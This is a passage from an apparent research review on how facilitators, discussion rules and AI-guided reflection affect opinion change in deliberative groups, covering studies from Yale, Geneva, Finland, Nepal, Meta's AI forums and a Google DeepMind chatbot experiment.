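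The Yale advocates used all four. They appealed to their own experience, gave arguments, nodded at comments they liked and, halfway through, steered the group toward exam preparation. Since every advocate did all of this, the experiment measures only the combined effect.

To separate endorsement from argument, a researcher would need four kinds of group. Suppose such an experiment used the earlier question about painful truths, with the same 0 to 10 scale, and produced these invented averages:

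| | No argument from the facilitator | Facilitator gives an argument for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator endorses neither side | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Facilitator says she favours honesty | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Endorsement adds 0.4 points on its own and 0.8 when the facilitator also gives the argument, so people seem to find the argument more convincing from someone who believes it. The Yale researchers had only the equivalent of the top-left and bottom-right cells, so they would have found a difference of 1.6 points without knowing how much of it came from the endorsement.

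They doubt that students deferred much to the moderators' authority. No moderator taught or graded anyone in their own group, and the arguments relied on information the professor had already given the whole class. But four of the 12 moderators were teaching assistants on the course. When they argued for an option that students had not chosen, 48% of those students changed their answer, compared with 33% when the other moderators did so. The difference could be due to chance, and the earlier paper gives no figure for neutral discussions led by teaching assistants.

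Park (2012) tested authority more directly in a laboratory experiment based on the Yale method. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* reports that moderators with greater expertise had more influence, but does not give the size of the effect or the subject of the discussions. The result suggests that participants deferred to authority if Park's moderators all used the same arguments, but it could reflect the quality of the arguments if the experts also argued better. *Logos, Ethos, Pathos* (Minozzi, Esterling and colleagues, 2012) addresses this problem with a field experiment on political attitudes, designed to separate the effects of arguments, a speaker's credibility and emotional appeals.

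Invited experts differ from facilitators because they inform a discussion without running it. Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* reports that removing the session made little difference. Participants could still defer to a facilitator, who also decides what happens next.

Another way to test the effect of authority is to have an ordinary participant make the same case. If a student reading the advocate's script won just as many votes, the moderator's role would add nothing. Spada and Vreeland considered planting such students but knew too few undergraduates well enough to trust them to keep the secret. Instead, they estimated statistically how students' chances of switching to the long paper depended on the moderator and on the rest of the group. The estimated effect of the moderator's advocacy was larger than that of support from up to half of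 the other members, but smaller than that of support from more than half. The margins of error overlapped throughout, so the comparison does not settle whether the moderator's role matters in itself.

The students also had no warning that a moderator might take sides. The 2013 article cites research showing that people can resist persuasion better when they know it is coming, and advises organisers to warn participants of the risk. A facilitator who declares a position at the start might therefore have less influence than one who offers a friendly tip. The experiment did not test this, because none of the advocates announced that they would argue for one side.

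In São Tomé and Príncipe, differences between leaders could include the effects of all four routes, which cannot be separated. If leaders reported the results themselves, the differences could also reflect how they did so. Real facilitators may use means that have little to do with persuasion. One of the two Yale researchers attended weekly meetings of the Participatory Budgeting Council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in early 2009, and saw moderators shout, interrupt and set the agenda strategically. Some warned that participants who criticised the city government would get no funding for their projects. Such threats may silence participants without changing their minds.

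### Whether the results apply to moral questions

Course requirements are arguably not a moral question, and the students' values may not have changed even though their votes did. All the arguments in the printed scripts appeal to students' own interests, such as saving time, preparing for exams or learning a useful skill. A student who wanted good marks for little work could switch to the long paper after hearing that the short one could serve as its draft, and still want the same thing.

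The objection applies less strongly to the study in São Tomé and Príncipe. A choice between, say, a clinic and a road depends on forecasts of what each would achieve, but also on value judgements about how much health matters compared with income and whose needs should come first. Leaders might have influenced the forecasts or the value judgements, and the results do not show which.

Moral views could be harder to change than preferences about coursework. The 2013 article cites studies in which deliberation had less effect on salient issues and on better-informed participants, and people care about some of their moral convictions and have long considered them. People may also be more reluctant to take someone else's word on a moral question than on coursework. But the students also understood the issue and had a personal stake in it, and a fifth of those with the popular view still gave it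 up when the moderator argued against it.

But there are also reasons to expect facilitators to have more influence on value judgements. Students could check a claim about workload against their own experience, but they couldn't check the claim that honesty matters more than kindness in the same way. Many people also have no settled view on a new question, such as how an AI assistant should behave, and they may be easier to influence. Among undecided students at Yale, four of five chose the unpopular option when the moderator argued for it, compared with two of eight under a neutral moderator, though these numbers are tiny.

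A similar experiment could test the objection. In some groups, the facilitator would make a claim about consequences, that in her experience distressed people are later grateful for the truth. In others, she would make a value judgement, that honesty matters more than comfort. Participants would then rate how often the assistant should tell a painful truth, predict how users would react, and say which value should come first if honesty and kindness conflict. If the claim about consequences changed only the predictions and the overall ratings, the facilitator would have changed people's factual beliefs without changing how they rank the two values. If the value judgement changed the ranking but not the predictions, that would be direct evidence that a facilitator can change a value judgement by expressing one.

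## Discussion rules, speaking turns and the order of steps

A facilitator who takes no side still decides who speaks first, how long each person may talk and what the group must produce at the end. She may also ask people to state a position before hearing anyone else, or to hold it back. None of these rules favours an answer, but in experiments some have changed how far opinions moved, how much people learned and how closely they followed the rest of their group. Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions on policy, and the one with the most detailed results concerned voting rights for foreigners, a question on which people's values matter a great deal.

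### Who speaks, and for how long

A group's decision rule can affect who speaks. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) compared groups with different numbers of women, deciding either unanimously or by majority. According to the summary in *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014), the gap between men and women in voice and influence disappeared when there were few women and the group had to be unanimous, or when there were many women and the majority decided. A likely reason is that unanimity gives even a lone woman a veto, while majority rule helps women once they have enough votes to win. A facilitator who announces at the start that the group will vote may therefore affect who speaks in the discussion.

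A speaking queue gives everyone the same right to a turn, but people differ in how often they use it. Kim (2025) measured these differences on Stanford's automated platform during a deliberative poll in May 2021, in which 664 young Americans discussed policy questions about electoral reform, a climate jobs programme and economic inequality. On the first day, participants spoke for an average of 208 seconds, and 61 of the 589 in the analysis never spoke. Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke 22% and 27% longer than others, and people who already had a degree spoke 30% and 54% longer than those still studying for one.

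These differences multiply in Kim's model. Among people who spoke at all on the first day, the model predicts about 150 seconds of speech for a woman of colour studying for her first degree and about 320 for a white man who already has a degree. However, the margins of error are much too narrow because the model treats seconds of speech like a count of independent events. The standard deviation would then be about 14 seconds, but it was actually 203. The pattern still recurred on the second day. Stanford's designers had considered a weighted queue that shared time slightly more evenly, but after early tests they preferred a simpler one whose order everyone could see.

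Kim also tested whether groups moved toward the views of the people who spoke more. Across 460 combinations of a group and an issue, the group's average moved toward the initial view of its more advantaged members in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how Kim defined advantage. Chance alone would give about half. Kim then looked at the most vocal quarter of each group. Participants moved toward these members' views on ranked-choice voting and away from them on one other issue. There was no clear overall effect on the remaining six issues.

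The study cannot show whether the queue caused this, because every participant used the same platform and there were no freely talking groups for comparison. A figure near half could also come from a mix of groups, some that followed their advantaged members and others that reacted against them. Kim's results do show that a large gap in speaking time need not produce a similar gap in influence on policy opinions.

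The order of topics affects how much time each one gets. At the start of each agenda item, the platform divides the remaining time among the items left. It lets a group run over by 20% on every item except the last. Suppose an hour-long session has 40 minutes left for four equally weighted items after the instructions and the choice of questions for the experts. A group that always uses the full overrun will spend 12 minutes on the first item, 11.2 on the second and 10.1 on the third, which leaves 6.7 for the fourth. If the case for kindness came up only under the last item, it would get little more than half the time spent on the first.

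The organiser normally sets the order of items and arguments, though the platform can shuffle the arguments within each side. Order also matters when the group chooses its questions for the experts. Participants rank one another's proposed questions, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. The group then edits the questions from the top of the list down, so time may run out before it improves those near the bottom.

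### Rules that hold a group back

When people who already agree discuss an issue, they often end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with, an effect called group polarisation. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) tested whether facilitation could reduce it in like-minded groups. Some groups had a trained facilitator who upheld rules for the discussion, and others had no facilitator. The facilitated groups polarised less. The experiment measured political opinions but did not separately measure the values behind them.

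In groups whose members already lean the same way, a smaller opinion shift may be the better result. If eight people who all rated honesty between 6 and 9 talked for an hour and ended up between 8 and 10, their opinions would have shifted a lot without anyone arguing for kindness. Rules that make people give reasons and consider objections could prevent such a one-sided shift, even if the facilitator never raises an objection herself.

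The comparison does not show whether the rules or the facilitator made the difference, because the groups without a facilitator also had no one to uphold the rules. Any simple comparison of groups with and without a moderator, such as Fulwider's in 2005, has the same problem. A third set of groups, with printed rules but no facilitator, would help. If they polarised as little as the facilitated groups, organisers could get the same benefit just by printing the rules.

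Facilitators also tell a group what it has to produce. In a Finnish experiment on nuclear energy, Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010) asked some groups to write a common statement and others to decide by secret ballot. Baccaro and colleagues report that opinions did not change in systematically different ways between the two, but that participants who wrote a common statement learned more. This is possibly because a group drafting a text has to agree on what it can claim, so its members recheck doubtful figures, while people voting by secret ballot can each act on a mistaken belief.

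### Three ways to open a discussion in Geneva

In March 2012, 122 students in Geneva discussed whether foreigners who had lived legally in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. At the time, about 40% of Geneva residents of voting age could not vote in cantonal or federal elections because they were not Swiss, and an assembly was rewriting the canton's constitution. Of the students, 44% were foreign citizens.

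Baccaro and colleagues gave the students no briefing materials or experts, so that they could study the effect of discussion alone. They randomly assigned the students to one of three openings, with four groups of nine to eleven people for each:

- In the "position taken" groups, the moderator asked everyone to take a position in their first speech and justify it.
- In the "no position taken" groups, he asked them only to introduce themselves at first and not to take a stance.
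- In the "reflection first" groups, he asked them to start with the values, principles and facts that might matter to the decision. After about 40 minutes, he asked them to take a stance and justify it.

Apart from these instructions, the moderators only managed requests to speak. They were all men in their mid to late twenties whom the researchers had trained. Each group talked for about 75 minutes and then had 15 minutes to fill in a recommendation form. The students then answered a second questionnaire. Their support for foreigners' rights, measured as the average of six answers on a scale from 0 to 10, began at 6.3.

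The researchers expected that taking a public position early would improve people's arguments but make them less willing to change their minds. Someone who has defended a view in front of a group may fear losing face by abandoning it, and may start noticing only the evidence that supports it. The researchers hoped that reflecting first would produce good arguments without this reluctance.

| | Position taken | No position taken | Reflection first |
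|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in support | +0.02 | −1.37 | +0.07 |
| Average size of change in either direction | 1.03 | 1.83 | 1.20 |
| Factual knowledge | Improved | No clear change | Improved |
| Contributions with relevant considerations | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| Empty contributions | 7% | 16% | 15% |
| Contributions arguing for the rights | 13% | 2% | 8% |
| Effect on a student's change of a 1-point rise in the others' initial median | +0.17 | +1.14 | +0.49 |

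Opinions changed most in the groups that began with introductions, where support fell by 1.4 points. Students in these groups showed no clear gain on a test of eleven factual questions, while students in the other groups learned something from one another. The groups that began with introductions also made the most "empty" contributions, meaning those with no proposal, relevant consideration, question or new way of framing the issue.

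Support fell with little open argument. In the groups that began with introductions, explicit arguments against extending the rights made up about 1% of contributions, and arguments in favour about 2%. Spoken arguments against the rights are therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift. Students may have changed their minds after hearing a story or thinking silently.

Baccaro and colleagues therefore examined how much each student's opinion depended on the rest of the group. For every student, they took the median initial opinion of the other members, which is the middle value when the opinions are put in order. In the groups that began with introductions, the estimated relationship was:

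change in support = −8.8 + 1.14 × (median initial opinion of the others)

A student whose companions had a median of 5 would be expected to drop by about 3.1 points, while one whose companions had a median of 9 would be expected to rise by about 1.4. The expected change switches from a drop to a rise at a median of about 7.7. The same student could end up more or less favourable to foreigners' rights depending on the table she was randomly assigned to. In the other two arms, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant. Baccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that students who had not stated a position were under more pressure to conform.

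### Why more change is not better reasoning

Opinion change and learning did not always go together in these studies, although many researchers treat opinion change as the main evidence that deliberation has worked, since people who arrive with hasty views ought to change some of them when they hear new information. In Geneva, the opening with the most opinion change had the least learning and the strongest group influence. The students who stated a position first changed their opinions least but gave more relevant considerations. In the Finnish experiment on nuclear energy, one way of ending the discussion produced more learning but no systematic difference in opinion change. According to Baccaro and colleagues, two studies of deliberative polling also disagree about whether learning drives opinion change. Luskin and others argued that it does, but Sanders, who studied Europolis, found no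 robust predictor of opinion change.

Stability is not necessarily a sign of good reasoning either. The students who stated a position first may have kept it because the arguments supported it, or because they did not want to back down in front of nine other people. A public commitment may help people resist group pressure because it puts them under pressure to be consistent. The students who stated a position first also argued for foreigners' rights far more often than the others. That could reflect better reasoning, or awkwardness about opposing the rights of foreigners who were sitting at the table.

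The average size of a change is also hard to interpret. It counts movement in either direction as positive, so even careless answering would make it greater than zero. Suppose the students' opinions had a standard deviation of 2.9, as in the honesty example, and 8% of the variance on each questionnaire was measurement error, in line with the scale's reported consistency. The average student would then appear to move by about 0.9 points without changing her mind, which is close to the 1.03 points in the groups that took a position first. Without a control group that answered both questionnaires but discussed something else, nobody can tell how much of the movement was real. The 1.4-point fall in average support is harder to explain this way, because random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out when support is averaged.

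The estimate of group influence depends on very few groups. Everyone at a table has nearly the same companions, so each slope reflects little more than a comparison of four tables. The method also creates some apparent influence. A student with an unusually high initial rating will, on average, have companions with a lower median rating. Her second rating is likely to be less extreme because unusual answers tend not to repeat, but it will look as though her companions pulled her down. This problem affects all three arms, so it cannot easily account for the whole difference between them. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the slope was probably steeper in the arm without a position than in the arm with one, but does not clearly show that it differed from the slope in the reflection-first arm.

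The reflection-first opening came closest to a discussion of values, since the moderator asked students to begin with values and principles. Its results fell between those of the other two openings on most measures. Baccaro and colleagues suggest that a moderator's request to reflect may not be enough and that people may need a more engaging task. They did not ask students which values they considered most important. A student who came to oppose voting rights might therefore have given less weight to equality, or might have kept the same values and changed her mind about what the vote would lead to.

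All of the students had filled in a private questionnaire before the discussion, so the differences between the openings came from what moderators asked them to say in public. If many participants have never considered a question, such as the earlier one about painful truths, asking each of them to state a rating aloud may lead them to spend the discussion defending a number they chose in seconds. A private rating would record where they started without giving them a public answer to defend. But it would not keep them from following the group, since the students in the groups with the most apparent conformity had also given private answers first.

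When people state positions aloud, speaking order can also influence their answers, because later speakers have heard earlier ones. If the first three people in the honesty group all say 8, a person who had privately written 4 might say 6, and the people after her would hear another rating in favour of honesty. Having everyone write down a rating and reveal it at the same moment removes the advantage of going first, although the group would still see where the majority lay. Baccaro and colleagues compared whole openings in Geneva, so their results do not show how much speaking order mattered.

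### Human moderators and automated ones in Finland

Most of the evidence on deliberative polls comes from face-to-face meetings. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an automated moderator can produce some of the same effects, which would make it cheaper to involve many more people. Stanford's first evidence came from comparing separate events. Participants in online polls on its platform were about as satisfied as those in similar in-person polls, but people were not randomly assigned to the two formats.

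A Finnish trial in November 2023 provided a better test. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, reported on this "citizens' parliament", which discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on the price and taxation of fuel. As Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, explain, the organisers drew a stratified random sample of 30,000 Finns, and 671 people took part. They then randomly assigned participants to one of three settings:

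| Setting | Participants | Moderator |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 200 | Human |
| Online, on Zoom | 234 | Human |
| Online, on Stanford's platform | 237 | Automated |

Moving a discussion online changes more than the moderator, so it helps to have three settings. Comparing the room with Zoom shows the effect of meeting online. Comparing Zoom with the platform comes closer to showing the effect of replacing a person with software, although the platform also has its own speaking queue and agenda display. Sitra (2024), a Finnish public fund, reports that the same moderators, more than 20 of them, worked both online and in person, so differences between individual moderators should not explain a difference between those two settings.

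Participants in all three settings received the same briefing and could question experts at three hearings. Each hearing had one neutral expert, such as an official or a researcher, and two who argued for or against an initiative. After the discussions, support had risen for a trial of supervised drug-use facilities and for legalising cannabis, while support for making fuel cheaper had generally fallen. According to Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, opinions in all three settings moved toward a more liberal drug policy and more sustainable fuel pricing. Grönlund concluded that the setting did not seem to significantly affect opinions or participants' experience.

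Lindell and colleagues had predicted no difference between the settings. A small trial could easily appear to confirm this because it would miss most differences, so the size of this trial matters. If the opinion changes of people in the same group of ten had a correlation of 0.05, the difference between the platform and Zoom would have a standard error of about √(1/237 + 1/234) × √(1 + 9 × 0.05), or 0.11 standard deviations. Even if the observed difference was exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.22 standard deviations in each direction. The trial could therefore rule out a medium or large effect on policy opinions, but not a small one.

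Dropouts could weaken the comparison. Gelauff and colleagues count 266 people whom the organisers assigned to at least one platform room, 29 more than the 237 in Sitra's figures. Some probably did not finish the surveys. If people left because they found the software frustrating, the remaining participants would be less comparable to those who met in person. The researchers surveyed participants three times before the discussions and once afterwards, so they can at least check whether those who left had held different opinions from those who stayed.

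The main problem with using the trial to assess facilitation is that the human moderators were probably passive too. The event followed the deliberative polling model, and Stanford's software follows that model's guidelines for passive moderation. If the Finnish moderators also followed those guidelines, the trial compared human and automated versions of nearly the same style. Opinions would then be likely to shift similarly under both, whether active facilitation has a large effect or none.

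Much of the shift may have come from the briefing, the hearings or the talk between citizens, which all three settings shared. The trial is still good evidence that software can provide passive moderation without greatly changing the result. It is no evidence that a facilitator who probes, reframes and raises missing views would have had the same result.

### Nepal and the effect of meeting online

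Reul and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in Nepal in May 2025, comparing discussion of agricultural policy on the platform with discussion in person. Gelauff and colleagues count 268 people in 40 online rooms, with a single 90-minute session. The platform used only audio, and the last phase of the discussion differed from the usual one. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal despite greater technical challenges.

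Agreement between two such different countries makes it less likely that the Finnish result was peculiar to people with good internet connections. But the Nepalese trial had a shorter discussion, so any difference due to moderation had less time to appear. It also compared online discussion with a meeting in person, which combined the effect of the moderator with the effect of distance. People who find it harder to speak to strangers in a room might be more willing to talk on an audio call, so software that moderated badly could still match the results of the in-person meeting.

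Between July and November 2025, the British innovation charity Nesta ran 36 workshops on AI in public services, half online and half in person in Newcastle, Birmingham and London. All used the same three-and-a-half-hour design. Nesta found no evidence that meeting in person was better. This comparison again concerned the setting of a discussion, so it doesn't show what difference a more active facilitator would have made.

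### Forums on generative AI and AI agents

Organisers have used Stanford's platform to ask the public about AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, used it to hold "community forums" about generative AI in 2023 and about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, in 2024. An industry-wide forum on AI agents followed in 2025, as did another on frontier AI and AI wearables. Gelauff and colleagues list the numbers of people and rooms, where a room is one group in one session. The last column shows the total time that people spent in the rooms divided by the number of people.

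| Forum | Countries | People | Rooms | Average time in rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, October 2023 | 4 | 1,602 | 166 | 2.0 hours |
| AI agents, October 2024 | 5 | 911 | 133 | 2.0 hours |
| AI agents, November 2025 | 2 | 535 | 68 | 1.7 hours |
| Frontier AI and AI wearables, November 2025 | 2 | 600 | 64 | 1.7 hours |

Two hours is short for a subject most people have barely considered. With about ten people at a time, each could speak for at most 12 minutes if the time were shared equally, and videos, instructions and silences reduce that further. The agendas usually list proposals with arguments for and against, so the answers are closer to policy opinions than to pure value judgements. Someone's answer to a proposal about what an AI agent may do without asking its user can still depend on how much they value autonomy compared with safety.

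Researchers have also examined whether the discussions in Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums changed who agreed with whom. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently the person with the higher rating in each pair of people still had the higher rating after the discussion. Ignoring ties, tau is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. Eight people make 28 pairs, so if three reverse, tau is (25 − 3)/28, or 0.79. If everybody lowers their rating by one point, the average falls but tau is still 1.

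Forum participants changed rank relative to one another more than people in control groups who only answered the surveys, so deliberation did more than shift everyone's views by the same amount in the same direction. However, a low tau could reflect either careful thought or careless answers, and it doesn't show that the queue, the turn limits or the nudges caused the changes in rank.

A larger forum would not remove errors caused by the discussion rules. When 166 rooms follow the same rules, chance differences between them tend to cancel out, but the effect of the rules does not. If the order of the agenda lowers the rating for kindness by half a point in every room, the final average will be half a point too low however many people take part, and a narrow margin of error will make the result look more trustworthy than it is. The organisers could detect the error by reversing the agenda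 in half of the rooms, chosen at random, and comparing the ratings.

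## Questions that prompt participants to reflect

A facilitator can ask questions that prompt participants to examine their own arguments, without adding one of her own. Asking such probing questions is a form of active facilitation. She may ask why a participant gave a rating, what they don't know, or what the best case is for the other side. A 2026 experiment tested questions like these on more than a thousand people. Both this experiment and earlier research on when members of citizens' juries change their minds measured opinions on policy, so the results apply to value judgements only indirectly.

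### Open and leading questions

An open question leaves the answer to the participant, while a leading question suggests one. Suppose someone in the invented meeting has just given an 8, meaning the AI assistant should nearly always tell a distressed user the painful truth.

| What the facilitator asks for | Open wording | Leading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Her reasons | "What makes you say 8?" | "Is that only because you like people to be blunt with you?" |
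| What she doesn't know | "What would you want to know about the user before deciding?" | "Can you really be sure the user could cope?" |
| The other side | "What is the best case for a low rating?" | "Wouldn't a kind person say something gentler?" |

The leading questions all push her toward a lower rating. The open ones suggest no answer, though the last two turn her attention to possible weaknesses in her view. Those two are impartial if the facilitator also asks people who gave low ratings for the best case on the other side, but asking them only of people who gave high ratings would favour kindness.

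Open wording can also hide an assumption. "How should the assistant balance honesty and kindness?" allows many answers, but anyone who gives one accepts that the two need balancing. Someone who thinks honesty always comes first has to challenge the question before she can give her view, which is awkward in front of strangers. "If honesty and kindness conflict, does one always come first, or does it depend?" presents her view as an equal option. A researcher who wants to know whether people hold a pluralist position should use the second wording, because the first assumes that they do.

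### Socratic questioning and the limits of thinking alone

According to Plato, Socrates compared his questioning to midwifery because it helped other people bring out their own ideas. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, trace the modern tradition named after the philosopher Leonard Nelson back to Socrates. A facilitator in this tradition avoids adversarial cross-examination and uses participants' own experiences to help them find the limits of their understanding. In a discussion of painful truths, the facilitator might start with a quiet member's phone call about her diagnosis and only later ask what principle it supports.

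Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that people reflect well without help. Mercier and Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved largely for argument with others, so people thinking alone tend to collect support for what they already believe. People also overestimate how well they understand things. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects. Many then realised how little they understood, and their views became less extreme. Asking people to list reasons for their views did not have the same effect.

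This kind of question is hard to apply to values. Someone can try and fail to explain the steps of a work requirement for health insurance, but the judgement that honesty matters more than kindness has no mechanism to explain. A facilitator could ask how a distressed user would react to bad news, but the answer would be a factual belief. To examine the value judgement itself, she would have to ask for reasons, exceptions the participant would make, or the best opposing view.

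### When jurors changed their minds

Goodin (2003) proposed that people could do much of their deliberating in their own heads by imagining themselves in the place of others. He called this "deliberation within". In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer looked for evidence of it in a citizens' jury that Niemeyer also examined in his thesis, *Deliberation in the wilderness*. In January 2000, twelve residents of Far North Queensland, Australia, spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through World Heritage rainforest. The first three days, which included a site visit and two days of witnesses, formed the "information" phase. On the fourth day the jurors discussed the evidence and wrote a report. They filled in questionnaires at the start and at the end of the third and fourth days. By far the most change in their attitudes came before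 the fourth day.

The jurors' opinions on policy changed a great deal. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) reports how each juror ranked five options, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it. At the start, seven of the twelve ranked closure last and two ranked it first. At the end, seven ranked it first, but one of the two who had originally done so now preferred to keep the road as it was.

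But the information phase also included discussion. Jurors had four hours of scheduled jury sessions and conferred before questioning witnesses. The facilitator encouraged them to be sceptical of what they heard and to check it, which is a prompt to reflect. An accident may also have influenced them. The bus was running late and turned back before it reached the communities that used the road, so the jurors got out on a steep stretch in the rainforest. One juror reported learning little that was new, but said the visit brought home the bigger picture, and made the value judgement that local access was not a good reason to compromise the area's "intrinsic values". Niemeyer and Blamey think a visit to the communities could have strengthened the case for keeping the road in the same way.

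Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, measured reflection separately in three Scottish juries on wind farms, with 47 members in all. Each jury spent one day hearing witnesses and, after a break of two or three weeks, another in discussion. Members answered questionnaires at the start and end of both days. On a scale from −12 to 12, average support for wind power fell by 3.1 points on the first day, 0.02 during the break and 0.8 on the second day.

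Over the break, average support rose by 1.1 points in the Coldstream jury and fell by 1.1 in the Aberfeldy jury, though neither change was significant at the usual 5% level. The figure for the break does not show these opposite movements, so it looks as if almost nobody changed their mind. The break also combined reflection with further information, which 88% of the jurors said they had looked for.

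Both studies leave open why the information phase had so much influence. The jurors knew they would later have to defend their views, which gave them a reason to think while they listened. Thompson and colleagues also cite research on an Irish mini-public in 2011, where a control group that received the same information but did not deliberate changed its opinions less. Researchers can find out what reflective questions add only by asking them of some people and not others.

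### Seven minutes with a chatbot

Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and MIT, made that comparison with 1,173 people in the United States. Each participant read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies. The first would end federal funding for public broadcasters. The second would require some people to work, study or do community service to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The third would let local police use live facial recognition in public. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 and then spent seven minutes on one of three randomly assigned preparations:

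- In AI-guided reflection, they chatted with a language model about their view, what they knew or merely assumed, and how someone who disagreed might reason.
- In written reflection, they wrote down answers to questions on the same three subjects.
- In the control condition, they watched an irrelevant video.

Everyone then gave a second rating and joined two other people who had done the same preparation. The 391 groups discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI, and participants then gave a third rating. The AI facilitator was therefore more like an interviewer who prepares people for a meeting than someone who runs it.

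| | AI-guided reflection | Written reflection | Irrelevant video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three | 128 | 132 | 131 |
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement from first rating to last | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
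| Change during discussion in the gap between a group's highest and lowest ratings | −0.56 | −0.45 | −0.37 |

The video was unrelated to the policies, yet 17.4% of the people who watched it changed their rating. The chatbot increased the share of people who changed their rating by 12.7 percentage points compared with the video, and by 7.1 points compared with writing.

Some of this extra change may not have come from reflection. When participants asked the chatbot for facts, it suggested that they search for themselves. Of the 53 people who received this suggestion, 22 reported searching, and people who searched moved by an average of 0.76 points before the discussion. That is more than other participants moved at any stage, but the people who searched chose to do so and may have been less settled in their views to begin with.

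All three kinds of group converged during the discussion, and those prepared by the chatbot converged most. Li and colleagues suggest that AI-guided reflection may prepare people for deeper consensus. But they tested only whether each kind of group converged, not whether some converged more than others. The reported p-value for the video groups implies a standard error of about 0.14 points. If the chatbot groups had a similar standard error, the 0.19-point difference between the chatbot and video groups would have a standard error of about 0.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

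### Better discussion, according to a language model

The main outcome was the quality of the discussion, which Li and colleagues measured with an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme first developed for parliamentary debates. Messages score points for justifying a position, appealing to the common good, responding to others, respecting people and their arguments, and looking for agreement. A bare "I'm against it" scores 0 for justification, and a message with two complete reasons scores the maximum of 3.

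Groups prepared by the chatbot scored higher than the video groups (Cohen's d = 0.31) and the writing groups (d = 0.27). Written reflection made no detectable difference compared with the video. The chatbot's advantage over writing is less certain than its advantage over the video, because it fell just short of statistical significance when Li and colleagues gave equal weight to each member instead of each message.

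The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed, where the effect compared with the video was d = 0.38. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the benefit was close to zero, but there were too few of these groups to be sure that the effect differed. In like-minded groups, opinions became more extreme during the discussion however participants had prepared. This shift was smallest after AI-guided reflection, but not by a clear margin.

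A language model, Google's Gemma 4, scored every message. The same model had held the reflection conversations, so it might favour a style of argument that participants had picked up from it. Li and colleagues also had another Google model score the messages, and the two models' scores for whole groups agreed closely. When people rated 108 of the messages, their ratings correlated with Gemma's at 0.70 for the total score but at only 0.05 for respect toward groups. The total is therefore more trustworthy than some of its parts. Of 21 comparisons between preparations on the seven parts, one was statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

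The index also rewards engagement with opposing views. A message that explicitly values a counterargument gets 3 points, and one that ignores counterarguments gets none. A proposal that bridges the two sides earns another 2. The chatbot had just asked participants to think about opposing views, so it had in effect coached them in something the index rewards. But the people who wrote down their reflections had answered the same question without scoring higher, so the question alone cannot explain the result.

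Two participants who strongly opposed facial recognition illustrate what the scores measure. One noted in a written reflection that the technology might help to find missing people, but spoke in the discussion only about misuse and mistaken identity. This participant's messages averaged 3.8. The other, who had talked with the chatbot, acknowledged the same benefits in the discussion while still arguing that privacy mattered more, and averaged 7.4. Both ended with a rating of 1, the strongest possible disagreement.

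Asking people what they didn't know had a less encouraging result. Of the participants who reflected in writing, 41.7% admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 21.5% of those who used the chatbot, which did not always ask about gaps. People who admitted a gap rated their understanding of the policy lower, but their contributions to the discussion were no better.

### Whether equal movement rules out steering

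Participants moved by nearly the same amount on average after all three preparations (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points). Li and colleagues infer that the chatbot does not systematically steer or over-influence people. This inference is weak because the averages ignore direction. They would be the same whether people moved in different directions or all moved the same way.

The eight people in the invented meeting start with ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. In each row below, everyone moves by exactly one point.

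| What happens | Second ratings, in the same order | Average movement | Change in the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People move in different directions | 2, 1, 4, 3, 7, 6, 9, 8 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Everyone moves toward kindness | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | −1 | 2.9 |
| Everyone moves toward the middle | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |

Average movement can't distinguish between the three rows. A change in the average shows the shift toward kindness but not the shift toward the middle. To detect the shift toward the middle, a researcher has to examine the spread of the ratings or how extreme they are.

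Li and colleagues report better evidence elsewhere in the paper. Average support for facial recognition and for the Medicaid requirement fell by about a third of a point, support for ending broadcasting funds barely changed, and the direction of change did not differ between the preparations. This counts against a strong push toward one side. It is less informative about a push on a single policy, because only about 130 people discussed each policy after each preparation. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a comparison with the video for a single policy would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, nearly as large as the declines in support for facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement.

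Li and colleagues also measured how far each rating was from the neutral point, on a scale from 0 to 3. After the discussion, the ratings of people who had used the chatbot were 0.01 points further from neutral than those of people who had watched the video, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.14. Before the discussion, the difference was 0.06 points. The chatbot therefore did not make opinions noticeably more moderate.

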